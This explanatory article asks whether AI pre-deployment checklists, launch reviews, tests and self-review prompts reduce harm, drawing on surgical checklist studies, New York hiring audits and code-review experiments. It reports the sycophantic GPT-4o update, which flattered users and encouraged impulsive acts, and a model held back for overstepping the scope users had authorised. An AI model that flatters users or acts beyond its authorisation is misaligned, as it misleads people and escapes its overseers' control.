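# Do pre-deployment checklists and self-checks make AI systems safer, or only make developers more confident?

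## The procedures, and the steps by which one could prevent harm

Before companies release an artificial intelligence (AI) system, their teams answer lists of questions about who it might harm, run it on test problems, and take the results to someone who can hold back the release. Since AI models began to write software and do other long tasks by themselves, developers have also started to instruct the models to check their own work. These procedures could make the systems safer, or they could leave the systems much the same and make developers more confident in them. The two outcomes look alike from outside because both come with completed forms and passed tests.

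### Four kinds of procedure

A pre-deployment checklist is a fixed list of items that a team must consider or confirm before it releases a system. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team, mostly from Microsoft Research, built one with the kind of people who would have to use it. By then many organisations had published ethical principles for AI, and some had turned them into checklists, but few had involved practitioners in the design. The team worked with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. It began with 14 interviews, while two team members and some colleagues drafted a first version from existing checklists and research. Two rounds of workshops followed, with 38 participants, who stuck notes on the items they wanted to change and coloured dots on the ones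 their own teams would find easy or hard. The researchers revised the draft after each round.

The finished *AI Fairness Checklist* by Madaio et al. covers six stages of a product's life, from the first idea ("Envision") to the period after release ("Evolve"). In the first stage, the team lists who will use the system or be affected by it, looks for ways it could treat some groups worse than others, and then revises the plan. If the team cannot remove a potential harm, it must document why and "consider aborting development". The same instruction applies in the next three stages, when the team defines, prototypes and builds the system. Before launch, the team also sets up a way to roll the system back. At launch, it must consider aborting deployment rather than development, and after release it must consider rollback or shutdown. The items deliberately contain no pass marks, as one practitioner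 had warned that teams could easily game an item asking whether they had met a certain number of criteria. The checklist opens with a note that completing the items will not guarantee fairness.

Madaio and colleagues worried about misuse from the start. They noted that airline pilots had skipped checklist items or bundled them together, with fatal results, and that surgeons had at first refused to use checklists at all. One of their participants remembered colleagues who ticked off a software security checklist and concluded that they were safe: "And they were not good." The project's web page, Microsoft's *AI Fairness Checklist*, credits checklists in aviation, medicine and structural engineering with well-documented success. Yet in the paper, Madaio and colleagues concede that little research exists on whether checklists work in structural engineering, which they take as the closest parallel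 because its checklists are meant to make people meet and discuss risks that nobody can list in advance.

The 2020 fairness checklist is now dated. Its participants worked on computer vision, predictive analytics, search and the chatbots of the time, and its items cover the unfair treatment of groups, not systems that overstep their instructions while working alone. The paper also records what practitioners expected of a checklist, as pilot studies had yet to be done.

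Other checklists put more weight on evidence. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) uses yes/no criteria, but a "Reporter" gathers evidence for each one and a separate "Reviewer" judges whether the evidence meets it. In one of the template's sample entries, the criterion is whether the team will compare clinical results across demographic groups. The imaginary Reporter notes that Black patients return to the emergency room more often than others at the same risk threshold, a disparity that a bare "yes" would not have revealed, though it would have satisfied the criterion's wording. The Reviewer marks the criterion as partly met and asks how the team chose the threshold.

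A launch review is a point before release when someone can approve, delay or stop it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, moves its most capable models from research to use by its own staff and then to the public. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move. In September 2026 the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

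In a pre-release test, developers run the system and compare its behaviour with some standard. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested each update of GPT-4o, the model in ChatGPT at the time. Fixed sets of problems measured skill in mathematics, coding and conversation. Safety evaluations, most of them about malicious users, could block a launch. Staff who knew the intended behaviour well did "vibe checks", the company's term for spending time talking to the model. The last step was an A/B test, in which a small number of users received the new version and the company compared their ratings and habits with those of everyone else.

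A self-review prompt is an instruction to a model to check its own output or conduct before it finishes. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) tests whether coding agents (models that edit a software project by themselves) stop too early, once the stated task looks complete. In the experiments, an agent submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. The researchers then run the review command in the agent's own software, and the same agent inspects the patch and fixes any further problems it finds.

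Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes several stricter checks in the documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code. A user can attach a script that runs a check and keeps the agent from finishing until the check passes, although the tool lets the agent finish anyway after eight blocks in a row. A fresh model can also try to refute the result, so that the agent that did the work does not grade it. Anthropic also advises users to have the model show evidence, such as test output, rather than just claim success.

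### Process, outcome and confidence

*Types of Health Care Quality Measures*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), distinguishes process measures from outcome measures. A process measure records whether people followed a procedure, or whether it changed how they worked. In health care, this could be the percentage of people with diabetes whose blood sugar a clinic tested, and in AI, the percentage of launches with a complete checklist. An outcome measure records what the procedure is meant to change, which could be the death rate in surgery, or defects, incidents or harm after an AI system's release. Most measures that health care organisations report to the public are process measures.

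AHRQ's *NQMC Measure Domain Definitions* sets a stricter standard, under which a process counts as a measure of quality only if evidence shows that it has led to better outcomes. Prescribing lipid-lowering drugs to patients with coronary artery disease qualifies, but AHRQ classifies a medical practice's having a policy against fraud as "management". Under this standard, the completion rate of an AI checklist would also count as management for now, because few studies link such checklists to outcomes.

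Confidence is how safe developers believe a system to be, stated as a probability where possible. It needs a measure of its own because it can move when nothing else does. A manager who sees a completed form may go from 90% to 97% sure that a system has no serious defect, although nobody has touched the system. The reverse also happens. A good test finds three defects, the engineers repair them, and the team comes away less sure of a system that is now safer. (How far a pass ought to move the manager's figure depends on how often a defective system would have passed as well.)

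Process and outcome can also change independently. A company can raise its completion rate from half of its launches to all of them by making the form compulsory, and its teams can comply by ticking the boxes faster. Incidents can fall without any change in procedure because the company trained a better model or fewer people used a risky feature. AHRQ similarly cautions that hospital outcomes have many causes, many of them outside the provider's control.

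### The chain from a check to a defect stopped

Take a serious defect to be a fault that would do serious harm in use. For a check to keep one from reaching users, four things have to happen in order. Some item has to cover that kind of defect. Someone has to carry the item out, which means doing the work and not only ticking the box. The work has to find the defect. And someone has to act on the finding, by repairing the system or stopping the launch. Hence:

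share of defects stopped = share that an item covers × share of those items that people carry out × detection rate × share of findings that people act on

The detection rate here is the share of existing defects that a check finds, counting only those that a checklist item covers and that someone has looked for.

OpenAI's checks on an April 2025 update to GPT-4o failed at three of these steps. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. By OpenAI's own account, none of its pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, a gap in coverage that remained although the company had discussed the risk for some time. The tests that did touch on behaviour were too narrow to detect the problem, and the A/B test was misleading because the users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI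 weighed their doubts against the good numbers and launched. Two days after the rollout was complete, the company could see that the behaviour was wrong, and it began to restore the old version the next day. OpenAI seems to have run the tests it had planned, so a measure of whether it followed its process would have given an excellent result.

This single case, which the company involved described in hindsight, gives no rates for any of the steps. It does show that the harm a released defect does is separate from the defect itself, because a quick rollback limits the harm even when every check has missed the defect. The formula counts only defects, so it leaves out this benefit.

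The procedures affect different steps in preventing harm. A checklist mostly adds coverage, by reminding a team of a kind of harm it would not have thought about. A test helps detect problems. A launch review governs the last step, which is whether a finding changes the decision. With a self-review prompt, one model handles nearly all the steps, since it decides what to look for, looks for it, and makes the repair. The stricter forms in Claude Code each strengthen a single step. The blocking script makes the check much harder to skip but does not expand what it covers. The fresh model is meant to improve detection, on the theory that a second reader is less attached to the work.

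### A worked example

Suppose a company makes 200 launches a year and 10% of them, or 20, carry a serious defect. The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. The checklist covers 60% of the defects, or 12. People carry out half of the relevant checks, so they check for 6 of those defects. The checks find half of the 6, or 3, and the company acts on 70% of what it finds, or 2.1. The procedure therefore stops about 2 of the 20 defects, and about 18 reach users.

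Completing every form doesn't change this. The second factor measures the work done, so teams that tick every box but do half the work still stop 2 defects. The company can truthfully report 100% completion in a year when the share of its launches with a serious defect fell from 10% to about 9%. It would struggle to notice even that fall, because with 200 launches and a 10% defect rate, chance alone moves the yearly number of launches with a serious defect by about 4 in either direction.

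The gain from a better procedure depends on which factor improves:

| Factor | Value in the example | Defects stopped if it rises by 0.1 | Defects stopped if it rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that an item covers | 0.6 | 2.45 | 3.5 |
| Share of items that people carry out | 0.5 | 2.52 | 4.2 |
| Detection rate | 0.5 | 2.52 | 4.2 |
| Share of findings that people act on | 0.7 | 2.40 | 3.0 |

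Because the factors multiply, the same absolute gain helps most where the factor is smallest, which here means carrying items out and detection. The differences are modest, though, and perfecting any one factor would still let at least 15 of the 20 defects through. To stop half of them, the company would have to bring all four factors to about 0.84. The table also leaves out how hard each factor is to improve. It is easier to get a team to carry out an item, which a manager can order, than to get it to foresee a kind of harm it has never met.

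The formula is exact only if each rate describes the defects still counted after the previous step, but in practice people measure the rates separately and multiply the averages. Suppose half of the items are easy to complete but rarely find anything, so people carry out 90% of them, with a detection rate of 10%. The other half are laborious but effective, so people carry out 10% of them, with a detection rate of 90%. Both averages are still 0.5, but the procedure now stops only 0.76 defects a year. If people instead carried out 90% of the effective items and 10% of the easy ones, it would stop 3.4. The first pattern seems more likely under time pressure, but the average completion rate is the same in both, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

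### Effects outside the chain

The formula covers only defects that already exist. A team that expects a review may drop a risky feature before anyone looks at it, and a count of findings won't include that. Such deterrence could matter as much as detection. If 2 of the 20 defects never arise and the check stops 1.9 of the remaining 18, about 16 reach users, nearly doubling the procedure's benefit. Madaio and colleagues hoped for a similar effect, which they called "productive restraint". They also thought that a formal list would make it easier for employees to raise concerns; one employee described being the "annoying squeaky wheel" in a process that had no set point for speaking up. Another recalled that accessibility checks had little influence at first, but that teams later held back products because of them. These hopes and recollections are not backed by counts. A review could also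 lead to more defects if engineers take less care because they trust it to catch their mistakes.

Developers can use a failed check at one launch to improve the checks for later ones. After the rollback, OpenAI said that it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and would treat behaviour problems as grounds to block a launch. If it kept to that, the failure in April 2025 led it to test later models for more problems and to act more firmly on what it found. A study that followed only the April launch would have missed these improvements and scored the procedure as worthless.

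Checks take time, and practitioners in 2020 felt this strongly. One, whose competitors worked to a weekly schedule, told Madaio and colleagues, "I get paid to go fast." Delay can improve or reduce safety, because it leaves time to find more defects but also holds up updates that repair known ones.

False alarms are easier to quantify. In the example, 180 of the 200 launches have no serious defect. If the procedure wrongly flags 5% of them, it produces 9 false alarms alongside its 3 true findings, so three in four warnings are false. If the company acts on 0.7 of all warnings, it holds up about 6 sound launches to stop 2 defective ones. That may be worthwhile when the harm is grave, but teams that keep meeting false alarms may stop responding, which would lower the 0.7. The testers who thought that GPT-4o felt off were right, and OpenAI has promised to give such doubts more weight. But it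 did not report how often its testers had felt the same about updates that turned out to be fine. Without that figure, nobody can estimate how many sound updates the company would hold up if it stopped a launch whenever testers hesitated.

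## Whether recorded checks are carried out

Companies usually judge how much of a checklist their teams carry out from the completed forms, which show only which boxes were ticked. In the worked example, a manager who saw 90% of the boxes ticked and assumed that 90% of the work had been done would expect the procedure to stop nearly 4 serious defects a year instead of 2.

The best evidence on whether recorded checks are carried out comes from surgery. In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Surgical Safety Checklist, which an operating team goes through aloud before anaesthesia (the sign-in), before the first cut (the time-out), and before the patient leaves the room (the sign-out). Most operating theatres now have to use it, and researchers can watch operations and compare the form with what the team does.

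### How a tick comes apart from the work

For *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (2018), Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues sent pairs of observers to watch 136 operations at a university hospital in Graz, Austria. A nurse coordinates the checklist and should tick a box only after someone has answered the question. The observers twice saw ticks for questions that nobody had answered, and twice saw the coordinating nurse answer the questions personally. In one operation, the team had ticked the time-out items during the sign-in, before it could have carried them out. In another, it ticked some sign-in items from memory during the time-out.

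These cases make up only 6 of the observers' 79 remarks. The most common complaint, with 22 remarks, was that teams held the time-out before everyone had arrived. The form would still look perfect, although the surgeon or anaesthetist might have missed the conversation. The observers also recorded eight sign-ins that teams performed but did not document, so a blank box is weak evidence that a check was skipped. Department heads knew the observation days a week ahead, which may have hidden some of the worse habits.

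False ticks have several ordinary causes. Someone who fills in a form afterwards tends to record what usually happens. Someone who ticks a whole page at once is no longer considering each item separately. Other items have no clear owner, because the person with the form can't do the work or see whether a colleague has done it. This may be true of a product manager who confirms that "the team reviewed the training data". Rewarding completion makes all of this worse, because a blank box can delay a launch the same day, while a false tick has no consequences unless something goes wrong and someone investigates.

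### Forty-five operations on video

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the records of operations with video of the same operations. The recordings came from one gynaecological theatre at Copenhagen University Hospital, where a system called the OR Black Box records video, sound, the patient's vital signs and equipment data. It captured 47 operations between August and October 2021, and the researchers could use 45. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, and a nurse ticks all of them in the patient's electronic record. On video, the researchers counted an item as complete only if someone said it aloud at the right point in the operation.

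According to the records, the teams completed 89% of the items on average, but on video they completed 47%. The recorded rate was well above the observed rate in every phase, at 80% against 40% for the sign-in, 95% against 47% for the time-out, and 92% against 57% for the sign-out. The records also included a sign-out for 42 of the 45 operations, but the researchers saw a sign-out in only 36, so at least six of the recorded sign-outs did not take place as the checklist required.

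Individual items varied much more than the averages:

| Item | Operations with a tick in the record | Operations where the researchers counted it on video | What else the researchers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity (sign-in) | 39 | 45 | Teams did this more often than they recorded it |
| Risk of heavy blood loss | 31 | 2 | |
| Check of the pulse oximeter | 36 | 1 | Staff did the check without saying so |
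| Introduction of the team | 43 | 3 | |
| Count of needles, instruments and sponges | 42 | 15 | Staff counted aloud in every operation, but often too early |

Some of the gap therefore comes from strict scoring. The researchers marked the oximeter and anaesthesia machine checks as missed although staff had done them. Staff who discussed the patient's position did so before anaesthesia, too early to count towards the time-out. Pooling all the items in the published counts gives a video rate of about 45%, slightly below the published average. As a rough correction, giving the teams full credit for the two equipment checks, the sponge count and the positioning raises the rate to about 57%, still far below the records. Strict scoring is less likely to explain the missed team introductions, which have to be spoken, though some may have happened before the patient came in.

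The records also suggest that nurses ticked items in batches. In 31 of the operations, 12 of the 15 sign-in items were always ticked. In the other 14 operations, five items were never ticked, and the gaps were mostly in the anaesthesia team's work. We would expect a more mixed pattern if the nurses had ticked each item as it came up. This is an inference from the counts, but it fits the division of labour, in which nurses tick boxes for checks that anaesthetists are responsible for. The sign-in also had no consistent leader. A theatre nurse started it in about half of the operations, and a nurse anaesthetist, an anaesthetist or a gynaecologist started it in the rest.

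Møller and colleagues also counted how many people in the room had stopped other tasks to take part. The share fell from 86% at the sign-in to 66% at the sign-out. The time-out has eight items, and its median length was about 40 seconds.

The study covers a single operating theatre and mostly planned, daytime operations, so 47% is not an estimate for surgery in general. Staff knew about the cameras, but the cameras had been running for almost a year, and any remaining effect would probably have made the teams more careful. The study also doesn't show that the omissions hurt anyone. Answering that question requires trials of the checklist's effect on patients.

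### How far completion varies

A larger study, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), collected observations of 854 operations at ten hospitals. Theatre staff who had no part in the operation recorded checklist use without the teams' knowledge. In an earlier survey, over 90% of responding Colorado hospitals had reported using the checklist.

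Teams confirmed the right patient and procedure in 95% to 99% of operations. They introduced themselves in 30%, and discussed expected blood loss in 19% and how long the operation would take in 16%. Three hospitals completed the pre-anaesthesia section in at most 5% of cases, while two others reviewed at least some of its items in more than 90%. Unlike the Danish study, this one doesn't compare a record with an observation of the same operation, because its survey asked whether a hospital used the checklist at all. It does show that a hospital's claim to use the checklist is weak evidence that its teams complete any given item.

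Biffl and colleagues suggest that some omissions were sensible, because a team that works together every day has little need for introductions. Developers could similarly argue that some checks are unnecessary for a minor update to a familiar model. But a tick looks the same whether the team judged an item irrelevant or never considered it. A "not applicable" box with a line for the reason would distinguish these cases.

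Even when records are honest, a compliance rate depends on what counts as compliance. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) reports a rate of 91% across 8,622 operations in 12 hospitals. This rate counts a section of the checklist as applied if the team completed at least one item in it. The average falls to 81% if sections that hospitals marked as only partly applied no longer count. Teams applied all three sections, at least in part, in 79% of operations. The hospitals collected the data themselves, and nobody outside verified it. Fridrich and colleagues warn that high rates of this kind can create "a false sense of safety".

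### Hiring audits in New York City

Researchers who study AI companies can rarely observe the work directly and rely mostly on what the companies publish. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, gives them more published evidence than usual. Employers that use software to screen candidates for jobs or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates of its use.

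The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with any ratio, however low, as long as it posts the result.

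*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3%).

The search can't establish whether the 95% of employers for which the students found no audit broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, so two companies with the same software can have different duties. An employer in the 95% may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may have posted the audit where the students did not find it, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. The paper's term for this situation is "null compliance",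 in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law.

An employer with a bad audit result has a financial reason not to post it. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year and notes that a discrimination case can cost far more. This may be why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Someone who judged the tools only by those audits would probably overrate them.

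In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report that, after hundreds of hours of work, they had found 44 reports covering 116 bias audits by November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, while according to an industry report, over 98% used applicant tracking software. The gap suggests that many audits are missing, but it overstates how many, because much of that software may fall outside the law.

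Many of the published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If another 20 women in the example above had applied without stating their sex, and the tool had rejected them all, the true ratio would be 0.67, but the audit would still report 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues show that missing data of this kind could often push a tool below the threshold. In such cases an auditor has carried out the check and the employer has a document to prove it, but the result may not settle the question the law was meant to address.

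The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, came closer to measuring non-compliance by examining how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the city's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state's auditors reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also tested the complaints line, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for its reviews but did not use it.

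Timko and Schmidt, who write for a consultancy that advises employers on Local Law 144 audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all the potential violations.

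These 17 issues are therefore unproven, and one company could account for several of them. They also come from companies that had published something, which are probably more diligent than the rest. Even if only half of the issues are real, the department missed at least seven of every eight real ones. It had carried out its reviews, in the sense that it looked at 32 companies and recorded a result.

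The city's oversight of its own AI tools has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reported in August that a follow-up by the comptroller found that some of the city's risk assessments were still voluntary and that its list of AI tools relied on agencies to report their own.

### Promises to the White House

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. Among other things, they promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws (red-teaming), to protect the models' weights from theft, and to publicly report what the models could and could not do. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

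Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator independently and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year later than most, came last with 13%. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

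A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. For most of the commitments, this shows only a lack of disclosure, since the companies had never promised to publish proof. A company might also have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered every risk named in the commitments, but the other 14 companies could have done so privately.

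Public reporting is different because companies promised the disclosure itself. If the researchers searched thoroughly and found no report of a model's limitations, the company did not keep its promise. OpenAI, the top scorer, missed two of the seven reporting indicators, on limitations and on appropriate uses. Some doubt remains because the commitments covered only models more powerful than the best at the time, and their wording was vague.

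The scores can also be too high. Companies that make no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because they had nothing to label. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company did other things that undermined it. The average of 53% could therefore be too low or too high as a measure of what the companies did.

### What makes a record trustworthy

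Direct observation gives the clearest answer, but it is expensive. A cheaper method is to draw a random sample of completed checklists and ask to see the work behind each one. Suppose a company samples 20 of its 200 launches in a year. If half of the 200 forms misreport the work, and inspectors can recognise a false form when they check it, the chance that they find none is less than one in a million. If a tenth are false, the chance is about 11%. A small sample is enough to expose widespread misreporting, but not to catch every false form. Teams should not know in advance which launches will be inspected, or they will take special care over those.

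Automatic logs take less work per check. Software that runs a test can record the time, the model version and the result without anyone ticking a box. Even the times alone would have helped in Copenhagen, where the electronic record didn't show when a team had completed an item. Fifteen ticks within three seconds would have shown that the team had ticked the items in a batch. But a log needs an alarm for missing entries, because a check that has stopped running reports no failures, just like one that always passes. Software can record that a safety test ran on the final version of a model, but many checklist items, such as thinking seriously about who might be harmed, leave nothing to log.

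For those items, a company can require evidence with each answer, as the Coalition for Health AI does when it has one person supply the evidence and another judge it. The company also needs to keep a dated copy of its records that the team can't later replace. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers and auditors in New York often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. One report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy, and they began making permanent copies of the rest.

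Someone also has to read the evidence. The city's department found one problem in the published audits from 32 companies. It could have asked the city's technology office for help in judging them, but did not.

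## Whether checklists make developers find more problems

A team can complete a checklist and still find no problems it would have missed without one. To measure what the checklist adds, researchers need a comparison group that does the same task without it, and preferably a known set of problems to find. The few experiments on developers differ in how closely they follow this design. Some counted the problems people found, while others recorded how people worked or what they said they would do.

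### Security flaws in code review

The most informative experiment comes from code review in ordinary software, where one developer reads another's changes before they enter a product. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two security flaws in 160 lines of Java code that registered new users of a web service, then recruited developers online to review it. The first flaw was that the code copied a user's details into a log file if the database returned an error, so anyone with access to the logs could read them. The second was that it scrambled passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly. The results cover 150 people, 71% of whom had at least three years of professional experience.

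The researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to four groups. One group received no special instructions. Another learned that the researchers were interested in security problems, and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same instruction and a checklist. The longer checklist had 22 items, which the researchers condensed from a popular 78-item list by OWASP, a software security foundation. The shorter one had seven items, all relevant to this code. Both lists contained items that pointed to the planted flaws, and the review software warned reviewers about unanswered items.

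| Group | Reviewers | Found the log leak | Found the weak algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Security instruction | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(For the last cell the paper prints 61%, but its count of 28 out of 41 comes to 68%.)

Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability. This figure is a ratio of odds, meaning the number of flaws found divided by the number missed. Counting both flaws together, the reviewers without instructions found 8 and missed 58, for odds of 0.14. The three instructed groups found 127 and missed 107, for odds of 1.19, which is between eight and nine times as high. The detection rate rose from 12% to 54%, or about four and a half times, which is still a very large effect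 for a request that takes a few seconds to read.

The checklists did not significantly improve detection beyond the instruction alone, which raised the detection rate by about 40 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that, for either flaw, the checklists could have raised or lowered the rate by nearly 20 points without the experiment detecting it. The checklists are therefore unlikely to add as much as the instruction does, but the experiment can't rule out a smaller, useful gain.

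No group received a checklist without the instruction, but a security checklist also prompts people to think about security. If a company gives one to reviewers who would otherwise look only at style and structure, it probably gets most of the instruction's benefit. If its reviewers already look for security flaws, the experiment provides little reason to expect a checklist to help further.

After the review, the researchers revealed the flaws and asked the reviewers why they had found or missed them. Reviewers without instructions often said they had focused on something else, such as readability. Three said that finding the weak algorithm was not their responsibility, and one of these assumed someone else would do a separate security assessment. In the checklist groups, the most common reason for missing the weak algorithm was lack of knowledge. One reviewer had considered MD5 and judged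 it "a good choice".

A checklist item on whether the code uses a strong algorithm can't help a reviewer who wrongly believes that MD5 is one. The reviewer examines the code, answers yes in good faith and leaves the same tick as an expert who has checked properly. An inspector who asked only whether the reviewer had completed the item would find nothing wrong.

Of the 76 people who received a checklist, 32 said it had helped, although their groups found no more flaws than the group with only the instruction. Some said they noticed a flaw when they reread the code because of a checklist item. They may well be right that the list helped, since it could have helped some reviewers and distracted others, leaving the average unchanged. But they might also have found the flaw on a second reading without the list. Ten people said they could have found the flaws without it.

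Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, only 165 finished. If impatient reviewers gave up more often when they had a checklist to complete, the remaining checklist users would be unusually diligent. That would bias the comparison in their favour, so it would not explain why the checklists failed to help.

A second reviewer may help more than a checklist. If two instructed reviewers missed flaws independently, at least one of them would find the log leak 71% of the time and the weak algorithm 85% of the time. The true gain would be smaller because reviewers who have never learned that MD5 is weak all miss it for the same reason.

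### What earlier experiments found

Asking for security can also improve what people build. Braz and colleagues describe a study by Naiakshina and colleagues, who asked 40 computer science students to write code that stores passwords. Half of the students got a task description that didn't mention security, and none of them stored the passwords securely. Of the 20 who were asked for a secure solution, 12 achieved some level of security. The researchers assessed the code itself, so the result can't come from people merely writing more comments. The same team later found a benefit among freelance developers.

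The older results on checklists are more mixed. According to Braz and colleagues, one experiment with students found that readers with a checklist found more problems in code and raised half as many false alarms. Another experiment with students found no significant difference in efficiency. Two experiments on documents that specify what software should do found no significant difference in the number of defects found. These experiments mostly compared checklist users with people who read however they liked but still knew that the task was to find defects. That resembles the comparison between the checklist groups and the instructed group in the 2022 experiment.

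A study of companies that invite outsiders to report security flaws was more favourable to checklists. Outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if developers had not followed OWASP's checklist while writing the code. Unlike the experiments, this study did not assign anyone to use a checklist. Teams that choose to complete one probably employ more people who care about security, so their software might have been safer than other teams' even without it.

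### Intentions after reading a code of ethics

A code of ethics is less specific than a checklist, but developers are often expected to consult both before making a decision. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

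All participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. They all then responded to 11 short scenarios, most based on questions developers had posted in an online forum. In each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

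The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The result stayed the same when the researchers excluded two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent 30 seconds on the company description.

One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected an official test and reduced the car's pollution only while the test lasted. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals with the code (43%) would write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 without it (38%). This difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 105 professionals, 100 also said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, so at least 37 people must have held that view and still agreed to write the software.

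The experiment had only about 50 professionals in each group, so it would usually miss a change of 10 percentage points. Some scenarios also left little room for improvement. For example, 59 of the 63 students and 88 of the 105 professionals said they would stay late at work rather than copy company code to a personal drive. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments outside software in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code of ethics, and two that found no significant effect.

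This experiment also did not test whether people notice problems, because each scenario presented the dilemma and offered two answers. At work, a developer might build test-evading software as a series of small technical tasks and never think of it as a moral choice. If a code of ethics helps people recognise such situations, this experiment would not have detected that benefit. It also does not show what people would do under pressure from a deadline and a manager, since choosing the honourable answer on a questionnaire has no consequences for them.

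When the researchers asked afterwards whether any scenario had resembled a news story, 19 students mentioned the emissions scandal. None of them had been willing to write the cheating software, but about 12 of the other 44 had been. This was the clearest difference between participants, and it was unrelated to the code. The researchers suggest that developers may make better decisions if they can connect a choice with the consequences of a real case. The comparison is weak evidence for this because students who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

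### A warning, a fairness tool and vivid stories

In *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science*, Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 data scientists with at least five years' experience each build two predictive models, in sessions of about an hour on separate days. One model predicted credit risk, and the other predicted income so that a state could allocate housing aid. In the first session, everyone worked without help. In the second, six people first read a short text about bias and the harm it has caused, and the other six used Aequitas, an open-source tool that compares a model's errors across groups.

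The text for the credit task was more of a warning than a story. It described a history of discrimination in lending and cited research in which 56% of female applicants would have received an unfair offer. The researchers then counted how many of 12 responsible practices each person followed, including inspecting the data for different groups, comparing several models and testing the finished model for bias.

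People who read the text followed an average of 2.8 practices in the first session and 5.7 in the second. Those who used the tool went from 3.7 to 8.2. Nobody tested a model for bias in the first session, but four of the six readers and all six tool users did in the second.

The researchers measured each finished model's false discovery rate, which is the share of its positive predictions that are wrong, and divided the rate for the disadvantaged group by the rate for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that these errors are equally common in both groups. The average ratio fell from 2.45 to 1.18 with the tool. It fell from 2.05 to 1.65 with the text, but with six people that change could easily be due to chance.

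Everyone worked without help first, so practice may account for part of the improvement. Of the 17 additional practices that the readers followed in the second session, only 6 were specifically about bias or differences between groups. Many of the others were good modelling habits, such as comparing alternatives and adjusting a model's settings, which people might do more of anyway after doing a similar exercise a few days earlier while researchers watched. But the increase in people testing for bias, from none to ten out of 12, is hard to explain by practice alone.

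The comparison between the text and the tool is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random. Even so, each group had only six people, and the tool group started with more good habits and with models that were less fair. All six tool users later changed their models, compared with three of the six readers. This finding is more useful than the fact that the tool users tested for bias, which is unsurprising because the researchers gave them a bias-testing tool.

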